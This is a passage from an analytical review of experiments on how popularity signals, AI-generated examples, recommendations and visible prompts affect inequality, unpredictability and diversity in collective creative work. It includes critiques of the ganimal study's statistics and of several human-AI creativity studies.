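They also report that signals had a significant effect on inequality among the eight list worlds alone (p = 0.004), and conclude that people rely more on signals when they have to scroll. That conclusion doesn't follow, because they didn't compare the effect in the list with the effect in the cloud, a test they had dropped for lack of data. The p-value also depends on assumptions about how Gini coefficients vary between worlds. A test that shuffled the labels instead could not give a value below 1/70, or about 0.014, because there are only 70 ways to choose four worlds out of eight.

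For the same reason, their suggestion that a platform could use a cloud to weaken social influence has little support. Their model assumes that signals add the same amount in both layouts, and the cloud with signals had the highest average Gini coefficient of the four combinations.

### Unpredictability and overlapping pairs

Signals raised unpredictability in the list by about 60%, from 0.016 to 0.026, while the layout made almost no difference (p = 0.786). The Music Lab also found that signals raised unpredictability. Epstein and colleagues had preregistered a comparison of only the 47 starting animals, but because 71% of the votes went to other animals, they departed from that plan and included every animal with at least one vote. This added data, but none from animals that existed in only one world.

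The p-value of 0.005 for the effect of signals is probably too small as well. Each of the four combinations of layout and signals has four worlds, which form six pairs, giving 24 pairs in total. The regression treats these pairs as separate observations, but each world appears in three of them. If one world happens to develop an unusual favourite, that single event will produce a large difference in half of the six pairs in its group.

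Political scientists have the same problem with data on pairs of countries, where a change of leader in one country can affect its relations with all the others. *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data* (Aronow, Samii and Assenova, 2013) found in simulations that ignoring the overlap between pairs grossly understates the uncertainty. Its correction becomes reliable only with about 50 to 100 units, far more than sixteen worlds. The ganimal evidence for an increase in unpredictability would be modest on its own, but the increase is plausible because the Music Lab also found one, with more people in each world.

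### More votes per person

Visitors who saw signals cast 0.74 more votes each (p = 0.018), and those who saw the cloud cast 1.32 more (p < 0.001). Signals and layout together explain only about 4% of the variation in how much people voted. But in a feed where votes determine what stays on the screen, an extra vote or two per person changes what later visitors see.

The Music Lab's two-stage model, in which counts affect what people try but not what they keep, is hard to apply to these votes. People have to play a song to judge it, but someone who clicks on a ganimal has already seen the whole picture. The click could reflect what drew the visitor's attention, what the visitor liked, or both. Epstein and colleagues regard feeding as part of the first stage, and Epstein's 2023 doctoral thesis, *The dynamics of attention in digital ecosystems*, likewise uses the ganimal experiment as evidence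 about what content people are exposed to.

Exposure is a more plausible explanation for the list, where visitors may never have scrolled to the animals at the bottom. In the cloud, an effect of signals would be harder to explain by exposure alone, although bigger pictures still attract attention. Clicks aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Epstein later built a research tool called Yourfeed that also tracks how long people spend on each post.

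### Measuring variety with ten body traits

The Music Lab recorded no features of its songs except their popularity, so researchers could not tell whether one world's favourites sounded different from another's. For the ganimals, Epstein and colleagues worked with a zoologist to choose ten yes-or-no questions: whether an animal had a head, eyes, a mouth, a nose, legs, hair, scales or feathers, whether it lived underwater, and whether it was bigger than a house cat. In a separate quiz, visitors saw sixteen animals at a time and selected the ones with a given trait. An animal's score for a trait is the proportion of raters who said it had that trait, so each animal is represented by a list of ten numbers between 0 and 1.

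The scores are rough because an average of 2.4 people rated each trait, so one person's opinion could move a score by half a point or so. Of the 449 animals with votes in this part of the analysis (elsewhere the article gives 434), 21% lacked a score for at least one trait. Missing scores were about equally common with and without signals, so they probably don't explain the differences between worlds.

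To measure the diversity of world $j$, Epstein and colleagues took every animal there with at least one vote and calculated

$$h_j = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det(\pi e\,\Sigma_j)$$

$\Sigma_j$ is the covariance matrix, a ten-by-ten table of how much each trait varies and how much each pair of traits varies together. Its determinant, written $\det$, measures how widely the animals spread across the space of possible bodies. The determinant is the variance when there is one trait and the product of the variances when there are two uncorrelated traits. Correlation between the traits makes it smaller. Suppose half the animals in a world have eyes and half live underwater, so each trait has a variance of 0.25. If the traits are uncorrelated, the determinant is 0.0625. If nearly all the underwater animals are eyeless, giving a correlation of −0.8, the determinant falls to 0.0225 and $h_j$ falls by about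 0.5.

The quantity is the entropy of a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, except that Epstein and colleagues print $\pi e$ where the standard formula has $2\pi e$. Cai, Liang and Zhou (2013) give the standard formula in full in *Law of Log Determinant of Sample Covariance Matrix*. With ten traits, omitting the 2 lowers every world's value by about 3.5 and leaves the differences between worlds unchanged.

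The model predicted a diversity of 4.55 for the list without signals and 8.30 for the list with them. The absolute values mean little. Scores between 0 and 1 can't have a variance much above 0.25, so with natural logarithms the printed formula can't give more than about 3.8, or 7.3 with the standard factor included. Epstein and colleagues presumably rescaled the traits or used a different logarithm. Neither would change which worlds rank as more diverse.

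### Were worlds with signals more diverse?

In the regression, signals increased diversity by 3.75 (p = 0.022). In the shuffling test, about 1% of shuffles gave a stronger effect in the same direction. If the logarithms are natural and the increase is spread evenly over the ten traits, each trait's standard deviation was about 45% larger in the worlds with signals.

The increase may not have been so even, though. Because the determinant multiplies variances together, it is very sensitive to changes in traits that hardly vary. For example, a world might have thirty animals that all clearly have heads, except for one that scores 0.5. If instead three clearly had no head and the rest clearly did, and heads were unrelated to the other traits, $h_j$ would be about 1.2 higher, a third of the reported effect. Since an animal with one vote counts as much as the favourite, three clicks would be enough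 to produce that difference.

The number of animals also affects measured diversity. Cai and colleagues explain that the determinant from a small sample tends to be too low, and their correction is larger for smaller samples. For ten traits and Gaussian data, twenty animals would give an average $h_j$ about 1.0 lower than forty animals from the same population. Visitors who saw signals voted more, which may have spread votes over more animals and raised measured diversity without any change in taste.

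This bias is unlikely to explain the whole effect. In the list, signals increased votes per person by 23%, and even doubling the number of animals would account for only about a quarter of the difference in diversity. The cloud increased votes per person by more than signals did, yet diversity was no higher there. Still, extra votes may have affected diversity more directly, if people fed an obvious favourite first and then something odd. A fairer comparison would draw the same number of votes at random from every world before calculating diversity.

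The predicted change in diversity from the cloud layout itself was −1.20 (standard error 1.50, p = 0.384). When Epstein and colleagues resampled the worlds 10,000 times, the cloud was more diverse in 14.5% of the samples. They report no difference between the layouts, but in their discussion they explain why cloud worlds were less diverse, saying that familiar-looking animals stand out when many are visible at once. That may be right, but the experiment doesn't establish that the cloud layout reduces diversity.

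### Dog faces and underwater animals

Epstein and colleagues also compared the typical animal in different worlds by averaging the ten traits over each world's voted animals. They then placed the sixteen averages on a two-dimensional map using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. In most worlds, the typical animal lived on land and had a head, eyes and a nose. In several others, all with visible signals, it lived underwater and had none of these features.

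From this, the researchers argue that many worlds without social signals converged on a conventional, dog-like ideal, while signals let worlds develop their own tastes. For example, someone happens to feed a strange sea creature, its picture grows, and later visitors feed it too. The researchers see the unpredictability of success, which others usually regard as a drawback, as a way for a community to explore unfamiliar possibilities. In a 2022 account, Epstein goes further and concludes that people use social signals more than their own preferences when deciding which ganimals to engage with. The experiment can't support that conclusion because it never compared the two influences.

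The evidence that worlds with signals diverged more depends on how one measures distance. On the two-dimensional map, signals increased the predicted average distance between list worlds from 0.041 to 0.073 (p = 0.030). When distance was calculated from all ten traits instead, the p-value was 0.053. The difference between the p-values is small, but the map was a favourable choice for finding divergence, because a few unusual worlds can largely determine its axes.

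The third measure, Fréchet distance, compares the spread of animals in two worlds as well as their averages, and it gave a p-value of 0.607. Estimating the spread of ten traits from a few dozen animals is difficult, so this measure may be too noisy to detect a real effect. But if signals had produced clearly different populations of animals, one would expect Fréchet distance to show it. All three measures were significant among the list worlds alone. Those results come from twelve overlapping pairs of only eight worlds, and the smallest p-value, 0.013, is again lower than shuffling the labels could have produced.

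Greater divergence and greater diversity are also not independent findings here. If 19 of 20 animals in a world have eyes, the variance of that trait is 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05. If only 12 of 20 do, it is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. A world that moves away from an almost universal trait becomes more varied in that trait, at least until the new form becomes almost universal. The same few worlds with eyeless animals could therefore have produced both results.

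The dog-like ideal may reflect what the software supplied as well as what people wanted. None of the ten questions asked whether an animal looked like a dog, but 118 of BigGAN's 396 categories are kinds of dog, so about half of all pairs picked uniformly at random have at least one dog parent. The designers corrected for this in only some of the hybrids they offered. Visitors did seem to like dogs. In a preliminary analysis in the companion paper, Epstein and colleagues found that people rated hybrids with a dog ancestor as cuter. The supply of dogs doesn't explain the difference between worlds with and without signals, since both started with the same supply.

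The results also don't show how tastes developed. Epstein and colleagues describe the "rapid evolution" of local cultures, but their measures combine all the animals that received votes over the two months. Tracking each world's average week by week would have shown whether the worlds without signals moved towards each other or stayed near the animals they all started with.

They suggest that social signals could direct attention to endangered animals that people find ugly, such as the blobfish. But if signals mostly amplify early luck, they could as easily favor animals that people already find appealing, such as the panda. A conservation charity would have to choose which animal gets the first votes, much as Salganik and Watts chose which songs looked popular when they falsified the Music Lab's charts.

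### From votes to what people generate

The experiment measured votes directly but offers much less evidence about what people generated. Epstein and colleagues report how many animals visitors generated, bred and named, but they don't compare those animals between conditions. Their trait analysis covers only animals with at least one vote, including the 47 present from the start. A world could therefore shift towards sea creatures because people bred more of them, or because they bred the same mixture as everyone else but voted for different animals.

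Votes and ratings could affect generation in at least two ways. A visitor could see popular animals on Feed 'Em and go back to breed something similar. The software also took 10% of the hybrids on Discover 'Em from the world's own highest-rated animals, whether or not that world had visible signals on Feed 'Em. Some of the drift between worlds could therefore have come from this sampling rule rather than from imitation. Only about one user in nineteen voted, so many people who bred animals may have paid little attention to the feed.

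People don't always build on what they vote for. *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions* (Youngblood, Nusz and Simon, 2026) analysed 130,882 images from Artbreeder, a site where users blend and modify AI-generated images. The images came from 368 "remix parties", each of which started from a single image. In the researchers' model, images one standard deviation more unusual got about 4% more likes but were remixed about 1% less. More complex images got no more likes, but users remixed them about 7% less. The researchers suggest that simpler images are easier to modify. These are correlations, and the model explains only 9% of the variation in remixing, but they are a reason not to treat votes as a measure of influence on later work.

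### Newer models and a later experiment

BigGAN is long out of date. Artbreeder started with BigGAN and a related model, and has since moved to Stable Diffusion and FLUX, which accept text prompts. Users of these newer models can ask for an animal that isn't a mixture of 396 categories, or for something other than an animal. The results on votes depend mainly on how people respond to counts, sizes and positions, so they have a fair chance of carrying over to newer models. The results on body traits depend much more on what the model supplied and how people could combine it.

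Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a newer image model. The closest later test used drawings made by people. For *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (2026), Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues recruited 1,008 participants to edit black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels. Each participant looked at up to twelve recent images, chose one, changed between 1 and 24 pixels, and added the result to the collection. The researchers ran 128 separate collections in pairs, and both collections in a pair started with the same image. Only one collection in each pair showed participants how many times earlier participants had chosen each image.

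Visible popularity raised the Gini coefficient from 0.61 to 0.69, almost exactly the same increase as on the ganimal site. But it reduced diversity on all three of the researchers' measures: how closely related the images were, how many pixels they shared, and how similar their content was, as measured by a vision model. Participants who saw popularity information also made smaller changes and were less likely to turn an image into something fundamentally different.

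The pixel-drawing study is the stronger evidence about diversity because it had 64 collections in each condition instead of eight worlds. It also undermines Epstein and colleagues' explanation of why their result differed from that of Lorenz and colleagues, who found that people's answers to factual questions became less varied when they saw other people's estimates. Epstein and colleagues proposed that social influence narrows opinions on matters of fact but can widen them on matters of taste. But the pixel drawings became less varied even though they had no right answer.

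Differences between the two designs might explain the conflicting results. Gautheron and colleagues asked participants to make images that others would choose, which gave them a reason to follow what had already succeeded. Participants also had to start from an existing image, so popular images led directly to more images like them. On the ganimal site, voting did not create new animals, and visitors could breed animals without looking at the feed. The studies also measured diversity differently. Gautheron and colleagues included everything on display, while Epstein and colleagues counted only animals that had received votes. By that second measure, diversity could rise if signals encouraged people to give a few votes to odd existing animals, even if the animals people created were no more varied.

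## What people make after seeing the outputs of others

Other people's outputs can affect what users make more directly than vote counts do, by giving them something to copy, extend or avoid. On the remixing site Artbreeder, Youngblood and colleagues found that when a starting image was one standard deviation more unusual than average, the new image was about 0.46 standard deviations more unusual. Starting images that differed more from each other were also associated with more unusual results, but the association was only 0.03.

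These figures can't show how examples affect people. Users picked their own starting images, so someone with odd tastes may have picked odd images and would have made odd ones anyway. The software also blends its inputs, which guarantees some resemblance whatever the user intends. Four recent experiments avoid the first problem by controlling which examples people see, and the second by having people write their own text.

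### AI ideas in a human feed

In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024) asked volunteers to think of creative uses for a tire, a shoe, a table, a bottle and a pair of pants. In the summer of 2023, 844 people contributed 3,414 ideas. Before writing an idea, each person saw six examples and ranked them by creativity. In the control condition, all six came from people. In the other four conditions, either two or four of the six came from ChatGPT-3.5, with or without a label identifying them as AI-generated. People who finished all five tasks went through every condition, with a different object each time.

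The human examples were the most recent ideas from the same condition, so each new idea replaced the oldest one on the screen. After about twenty contributions, the chain started again from ideas collected in earlier studies. There were seven chains for each object in each condition, or 175 separate chains in total. ChatGPT's ideas came from outside the chains and weren't based on what participants had written, so they couldn't change along with the group's ideas.

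A language model trained on human ratings scored the originality of each idea from 1 to 5. ChatGPT's ideas scored 0.62 points higher than the human ideas from earlier studies, but participants who saw them did not produce measurably more original ideas themselves. The estimated effects ranged from −0.03 to 0.05, with standard errors of about 0.11, which rules out a gain near 0.62 but not one of about 0.2.

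AI examples seemed to affect how varied the ideas were as a group. Ashkinaze and colleagues converted each idea into a list of numbers representing its meaning, measured the distance between every pair of ideas, and multiplied the median distance by 100. With four AI examples on the screen, the result was 1.2 points higher than in the control condition when the examples were labeled and 0.8 points higher when they weren't. With two, it was 0.5 points higher with labels and 0.6 points lower without them. The researchers conclude that high but not low exposure to AI ideas increases collective diversity.

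The p-values behind these comparisons are too small. For each object and condition, the researchers drew 50 ideas at random, calculated the median distance, repeated this 50 times, and treated the 50 draws as separate observations. But each draw came from the same hundred or so ideas, so the draws overlapped heavily. Making more draws would have lowered the p-values even with no new participants.

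The trend over a chain is more informative. In the researchers' model, the median distance in the control condition fell by about 5 points between the seventh and twentieth contributions. With four AI examples, it rose by about 2 points, probably too little to distinguish from no change. The AI examples therefore seem to have stopped a decline in diversity, although Ashkinaze and colleagues describe the result as AI increasing the speed at which diversity develops.

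Copying from the screen doesn't fully explain that decline. The researchers measured it by comparing ideas at the same position in different chains, such as the seventh idea in each. People in different chains never saw each other's ideas, so separate groups must have been drifting towards similar ones, perhaps because a few obvious uses, such as a tire swing, eventually come up everywhere. The researchers also measured how far each person's idea was from the examples on that person's screen, and found no difference between the conditions (p = 0.98). AI examples may therefore have widened the range of ideas across the groups without making any one feed noticeably more varied.

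### When AI builds on what it sees

On a generation platform, many AI outputs are remixes of what is already in the feed. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when AI agents respond to the group's work as well as adding to it. They arranged contributors in a five-by-five grid. In each of 25 rounds, the contributor at each place chose a story from a neighbouring place, elaborated on it, and passed the new version on.

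Every network began with the same short story, in which John can't find his front-door key and then hears his cat playing with it inside. One network had only people, another had only copies of GPT-4o, and a third had both. Each person contributed only once.

The AI-only network began with the most diverse stories, but its diversity score fell by 0.034. The mixed network began about as low as the human one, rose by 0.098, and ended highest. The three networks' average scores were between 0.82 and 0.88. A separate group of 100 people rated the stories' creativity from 1 to 5, and the mixed network had the lowest average, at 2.33, compared with 2.48 for the human network and 3.57 for the AI-only one. The mixed network's ratings rose by 0.26 over the experiment, but the AI-only network's rose by more.

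The words used in the stories may explain the changes in diversity. People kept the original plot, and "John", "cat" and "keys" were still common in the human network at the end. GPT-4o dropped these words early, which made its first stories very different from one another, but it then kept returning to its own themes. Words such as "celestial", "danced" and "dreams" appeared and persisted in the AI-only network. Shiiku and colleagues argue that in the mixed network, people provided continuity and the AI provided novelty.

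This explanation is hard to test because the diversity measure compares the words that stories use. All the stories in a network began with the same words, so diversity rises when writers drop them, even if the replacements aren't very imaginative. A mixed network of human and AI writers would also produce varied stories even if neither kind influenced the other. One could check this by combining half the stories from the human network with half from the AI-only network and measuring their diversity. But if mixing the two kinds of writer were the whole explanation, the mixed network should have been more diverse than the human one from the beginning, and it wasn't.

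A bigger problem is that there was only one network of each kind. Twenty-five places and 25 rounds make 625 stories, which is the total number of contributions in each condition. The finding that mixed networks end up most diverse therefore rests on one mixed network. The stories in a network descend from one another, so a single early story about the cosmos could have influenced dozens of later ones. If the experiment were repeated, the stories in the AI-only network might converge on a different theme, or take longer to converge.

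Evidence of similar convergence on a real platform is also limited. Youngblood and colleagues report that images in Artbreeder's remix parties became less unusual and closer together over time, drifting towards themes such as steampunk scenes and alien architecture. But in their model, images became less unusual by only about 0.01 standard deviations for each standard deviation of time. They measured closeness as the distance between a new image and the images it came from, not as the variety of a whole party. The drift could be larger than this estimate because the model adjusts for how unusual the starting images were, and earlier drift may have already made those images less unusual.

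### When there is a target to find

A fall in diversity can be a sign of progress if people are looking for something specific. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026), players guessed a hidden word and got a score for how close in meaning each guess was. A game had ten rounds of ten guesses, and at the start of each round the player saw the best guess so far and its score.

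Some people played all ten rounds of a game alone. In the other groups, a different player took over each round, and the players were all people, all copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash (a Google model from June 2025), or a random mixture of the two. The experiment included roughly 200 games of each kind, so its results are much steadier than those from an experiment with a single network per condition.

Li and colleagues measured lexical diversity, the proportion of guesses in a game that were distinct words. It was 0.86 for people playing alone, 0.58 for mixed groups of people and AI, and 0.37 for AI-only groups. Groups of people fell between the mixed groups and people playing alone. The researchers measured performance as the best score in each round, averaged over all rounds. Mixed groups scored highest, at 87.8, and AI-only groups scored lowest, at 65.3. Groups of people did better than people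 playing alone, and had caught up with the mixed groups by the last two rounds.

Moderately diverse guesses gave the best results. If the hidden word is "satellite" and someone discovers that "rocket" scores well, "orbit" and "moon" become much better guesses than "soup", so a group that uses the clue well will produce less varied words. But a clue can also mislead. When the hidden word was "compass", the AI-only groups' guesses clustered around musical instruments and other narrow categories, and the groups often failed to move beyond them.

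People handled this better than Gemini because they adjusted to the score. They tended to try something unrelated when the best guess so far was poor, and stayed near it when it was good. Gemini stayed near the best guess in 99% of rounds, whatever the score. Li and colleagues used another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, to classify the strategies, so the exact percentage depends on its classifications.

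People scored about the same in mixed groups as in all-human groups, but the AI agents scored much higher than they did in all-AI groups. Since the mixed groups outscored the all-human groups overall, most of the gain must have come from the AI agents' rounds. People seem to have moved the search into a promising area, which the AI agents then explored efficiently.

When the researchers raised the model's temperature, a setting that makes its choices more random, it used a slightly wider range of words but scored no better. But Gemini and GPT-5.1 together averaged 72.8, compared with 65.3 for Gemini alone and 64.1 for GPT-5.1 alone. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) reports that combining two models in a story-writing network also brought part of the benefit of a mixed group. Combining players may help because they search in different ways.

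The diversity figures also partly reflect memory. Someone who plays all ten rounds remembers most of the words that have failed. A new player sees only the best guess and may waste turns on words that earlier players tried. This would lower diversity in every group where players took turns, even if each player was as adventurous as a person playing alone.

A user of a generation platform who wants a diagram of the heart has a specific target in mind. If the results become more alike as the user looks at other people's diagrams and tries again, they may be getting closer to what the user needs. A user who is browsing for ideas has no such target, so the same loss of variety has no obvious benefit.

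A target can also help a rare discovery survive. In their review, Youngblood and colleagues describe an experiment on a problem with a counterintuitive solution that only one in 600 people found alone. When the experimenters put three AI agents that used the solution into the first generation of players, it spread to people and lasted through four later generations with no AI in them. Shiiku and colleagues' story network had no correct version of the story and no comparable reward for keeping what the AI had added.

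### Choosing whose ideas people see

AI can also influence what people make without producing any examples. Baten, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Enhance Creativity in Social Networks*, built SocialMuse, which recommends whose ideas a person should look at. They tested it in ten trials with 420 people in total. In each trial, six people first wrote down alternative uses for five everyday objects. Another 36 people then worked through the same objects, half of them with recommendations and half without.

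For each object, participants first listed ideas on their own for three minutes. They then read the ideas of the two people they were following and added any new ideas these inspired. Finally, they rated the ideas of all six people and chose which two to follow for the next object. SocialMuse recommended two of the six, but participants could ignore the recommendations.

SocialMuse used data from 360 people in earlier experiments to predict how many new ideas a person would have after reading the ideas of each of the fifteen possible pairs of people. An idea counted as new if nobody who had already finished that round in the same group had suggested it. This created a trade-off, because reading a very inventive person's ideas might help, but people who all read the same person tend to think of the same things. In larger groups, SocialMuse gave more weight to who was already following whom.

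| | No recommendations | With recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct ideas per group in each round | 55.2 | 63.9 |
| New ideas per person in each round | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Gini coefficient of follower counts | 0.32 | 0.25 |

The groups with recommendations produced 16% more distinct ideas, and followers were spread more evenly among the six people. Because everyone had to follow exactly two people, the Gini coefficient couldn't go above 0.67, so 0.32 is already a fair amount of concentration. The difference in concentration appeared only once a group had more than about ten members.

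Baten and colleagues suggest that spreading out people's sources reduced the overlap between their ideas. That is plausible, but the experiment compared SocialMuse only with no recommendations. Recommending two people at random would also have spread out the followers and might have worked nearly as well. The recommendations came with a short explanation, sometimes that they would reduce redundancy, which may have reminded participants to be original. They already had a reason to be original, because the researchers paid a bonus for ideas nobody else had. Part of the increase could also come from people writing more.

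Still, the experiment suggests that how much users' screens overlap matters, as well as what each screen shows. A platform that shows everyone the same page of top images gives them all the same examples. Youngblood and colleagues' review describes a similar pattern in research on group problem-solving. When everyone can see everyone else's work, a group quickly agrees on a solution, which helps if the problem is easy. When people see only part of the group's work, different approaches survive for longer, and some groups reach complex solutions that fully connected groups never find.

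### Knowing that an example came from AI

Ashkinaze and colleagues report that labelling AI ideas had no overall effect. But in their comparisons between conditions, diversity was higher with labels than without, by 0.4 points with four AI examples and 1.1 points with two. If differences of this size are noise, the increases of 0.8 and 1.2 points that they attribute to high exposure might be noise too.

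The experiment also tested labels mainly on people who already had reason to suspect that some ideas came from AI. Its introduction told everyone that they would see ideas from earlier participants and from ChatGPT, so people who saw no labels could still guess which ideas were ChatGPT's. The researchers had ChatGPT keep its ideas to about five words so that length wouldn't give them away.

Labels may affect some people more than others. Ashkinaze and colleagues measured how closely a person's idea resembled the nearest AI example, and report that labels made a difference for people who considered themselves uncreative but not for those who considered themselves creative. The evidence for an effect in the first group is weak. With labels, their ideas were less similar to the AI examples when they saw four examples and more similar when they saw two, and neither difference was significant.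 The researchers also found that people stayed closer to labelled AI ideas when the object was difficult, but they had only five objects and call this result speculative.

Believing that they are working with an AI can make people take more risks or conform more. Youngblood and colleagues' review describes an experiment in which musicians felt less judged and took more risks when they thought they were improvising with an AI, even though a hidden person was playing the responses. But the review also cites evidence that people conform more when they believe an associate is an AI. These effects couldn't have played much part in the mixed groups that wrote stories or guessed words. Li and colleagues didn't tell players that some guesses might come from AI. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, a revised version of the story experiment, reports that its participants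 didn't know about the AI either. People may respond differently on a platform where everyone knows that the images are AI-generated.

Recommending a person may also affect how users judge that person's ideas. In the SocialMuse experiment, participants rated the same ideas as slightly more novel, by 0.04 on a five-point scale, when the system recommended the person who had written them. Baten and colleagues attribute this difference to the recommendation, but SocialMuse based its recommendations partly on how different each person's ideas were from the user's own. The recommended people's ideas may therefore have really been newer to that user. Isolating the effect of the recommendation would require assigning recommendations at random.

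### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in too many ways to say which difference matters most:

| | Examples on the screen | What AI did | Right answer? | Main result for variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | Six ideas | Supplied ideas from outside the group | No | Slightly higher with four AI ideas |
| Shiiku and colleagues | Neighbours' stories | Rewrote the group's stories | No | Fell with AI only, rose most in the mixed network |
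| Li and colleagues | Best guess so far | Took turns at guessing | Yes | Lowest with AI only, intermediate in mixed groups |
| Baten and colleagues | Two people's ideas | Recommended people to follow | No | 16% more distinct ideas |

GPT-4o discarded the story it was given, while Gemini stayed close to the best guess in the word game. The models differ, but the tasks probably matter more. Asking a model to elaborate creatively on a story encourages changes, while showing it a score encourages answers close to whatever scored well. People also behaved differently in the two tasks, keeping John and his cat in the stories but trying unrelated words in the game. Whether AI examples add variety to a group therefore depends partly on what its members would have done without them.

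It also matters whether the AI's contributions are independent of the group. ChatGPT kept supplying ideas for using a tire from outside the group, and these seem to have prevented a decline in variety. In the AI-only story network, each copy of GPT-4o worked from stories by other copies, and variety fell. Studies often find that people working alone with an AI tool produce similar results, perhaps because they all draw on the same model. An AI image in a feed could give a viewer an idea that nobody in the group would have had, or it could be another version of a theme that the model favours.

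The effect of the number of examples is harder to assess. Ashkinaze and colleagues always showed six ideas, replacing human ideas with AI ones to increase the AI share. Their results therefore can't show whether a screen with sixty examples affects people differently from a screen with two. Li and colleagues showed a single best guess, which directs everyone to the same place, but when they gave AI players the full history of guesses instead, the scores hardly changed. They didn't try this with people, who might have used the history to avoid repeating failed guesses.

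Similarly, ideas passed along a chain in two of the experiments and around a grid in another, but none of the three compared network shapes while keeping the task the same. The SocialMuse experiment came closest, because its recommendations changed who followed whom. But participants read only the ideas of the original six people, not each other's, so an idea could not spread from one participant to the next as it would on a platform.

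The models in these experiments are also much less capable than those of late 2026, and newer ones may abandon poor clues more reliably. All four experiments used text, and participants saw only finished ideas, stories or guesses. A platform that also shows the prompt behind each image lets users copy the method as well as the result.

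## Visible prompts, templates and remix buttons

When a platform shows the prompt behind each image, users can paste that prompt and get a similar image within a minute. Visible prompts should also help novices learn which words work, but they could lead users to adopt the same wording and so make similar images.

### Reading, filling in and remixing

Suppose Ruth's lighthouse prompt includes the phrase "lit from below". If Owen reads the prompt, he may use the phrase in a picture of a dog. He has to work out which words produced the effect he likes, but he chooses the rest of the picture himself.

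A prompt template's author writes most of the prompt and leaves blanks for other users to fill, as in "a [building] in a storm, lit from below". A user who types "windmill" can get a good picture without knowing why the wording works. Every picture made from this template has the same storm and lighting in common.

With a remix button, Owen doesn't have to read anything, and whatever he doesn't change carries over from Ruth's image or prompt. The button can also record that his picture came from hers, which pasted text doesn't do. A platform can offer remixing while keeping the prompt hidden, so making prompts visible and making remixing easy are separate design decisions. None of the studies below compares the two directly.

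### Learning from other people's prompts

Reza, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2024) built PromptHive, a shared prompt library, and tried it with ten people who had written hints for an online mathematics tutor. The participants knew mathematics well, but most knew AI mainly through ChatGPT. In 90-minute group sessions, each person first wrote a prompt for generating hints for any problem in an algebra textbook. They then tried and upvoted each other's prompts, and adapted them to the book's 59 lessons.

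The software logged how participants used the library. They changed a textbook prompt to suit the lesson for 51 of the lessons and used one unchanged for only eight. The most influential prompt, which four other people built on, had no upvotes. With so few prompts, this is little more than an anecdote, but on Artbreeder too, the images people liked weren't always the ones they remixed. Sorting a library by upvotes could make the most useful prompts harder to find.

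The evidence that the library gave people new ideas comes only from interviews. One participant said that other people's prompts contained requests they would never have thought of. Another, who taught seventh grade, said that a prompt addressed to a college tutor reminded them who the students would be. The final version of this teacher's textbook prompt, which Reza and colleagues print, is still about special-education students. But participants wrote the textbook prompts before testing each other's prompts, so any change would have appeared in the lesson prompts.

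No group worked without the library, so the study can't show how much the library helped. Participants rated their workload at 27 out of 100 with PromptHive and 55 when writing hints by hand, but that compares using AI with not using it. The larger part of the project, which recruited 358 college students and analysed 225, randomly assigned students to PromptHive's hints or handwritten ones. Test scores rose by 8.1 percentage points with PromptHive's hints and 7.5 with handwritten ones, which was not a significant difference. This doesn't show the library's effect either, because it tests the hints and not whether anyone learned to write better prompts. To test that learning, the researchers would have had to hide the library from some of the writers and later ask everyone to write a prompt without it.

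In *PromptMap*, Adamkiewicz, Romanowski and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 60 people to three versions of an image generator, 20 to each. One version had no examples. Another had a search box that returned a grid of the nearest matches with their prompts. The third had a zoomable map of example prompts that placed images of similar subjects close together, so someone looking for a barbecue might also come across garden parties. Everyone made a desktop wallpaper and a picture for a birthday card.

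Afterwards, participants rated their workload, the tool's usability and support for creativity, and their satisfaction with their images. The three groups did not differ significantly on any scale. With 20 people per group, comparing two groups would reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit from the examples. Exploring the examples also seems to have taken time. People with the map averaged 623 seconds, compared with 549 for the grid and 408 without examples, although times varied widely within each group.

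Adamkiewicz and colleagues did not report how varied the finished images were. They acknowledge that PromptMap lets people avoid the intricacies of prompting rather than learn them.

The researchers then interviewed 12 people who had used all three versions, mostly researchers and engineers. Participants said that without examples they worked by trial and error, adding or removing a word to see what happened. With examples, they looked for an image close to what they wanted and edited its prompt. They also said that the map's grouping led them to ideas they hadn't started with, and that its examples were more varied than the grid's.

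The map's layout may not explain the wider exploration, because the map and the grid used different collections of prompts. The grid searched prompts that people had written for the image model Stable Diffusion. The map displayed about 12 million prompts written by a language model, which the researchers had instructed in stages so that the prompts would cover many subjects. The researchers also left out stock keywords such as "4k". Showing the same prompts in both layouts would test whether the map itself encourages wider exploration.

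Participants' impressions weren't always accurate. One preferred the map's prompts because they seemed longer, but those prompts averaged 17 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 38 for the others.

### Templates and the search for unusual words

Chang, Druga and colleagues (2023), in *The Prompt Artists*, interviewed 11 prolific users of image models at a large American technology company and collected 161 survey responses from users there. Five of the 11 made templates for other people. One template describes an "audacious and whimsical fantasy house" and leaves its shape and location blank. When the shape was a strawberry, the model drew European-looking windows if the location was Paris and Japanese-looking doors if it was Tokyo. Filling in a blank can therefore change details the prompt doesn't mention, so images made from one template can vary more than their prompts do.

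Making a template takes some work. One interviewee would try a prompt, pick out the best results, and reword the prompt until the model produced something similar every time. Some interviewees then shortened their prompts. They might start with several phrases for the same effect, such as "high res" and "crystal clear", and remove them one at a time as long as the results didn't get worse. Other users could learn more from the finished template than from an ordinary prompt, because less of its wording is superfluous, but those who only fill in the blanks have little reason to study the rest.

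The same group of users worked to keep their pictures from looking like everyone else's. One read architecture blogs for vocabulary, and another wrote "intricate" where most people would write "detailed", because common words tended to give uninspiring pictures. A third looked for the model's mistakes, such as faulty reflections in mirrors, and developed them into a style. One ran finished pictures through an image search to check that nothing similar existed, partly because they worried that the model had memorised an image from its training data.

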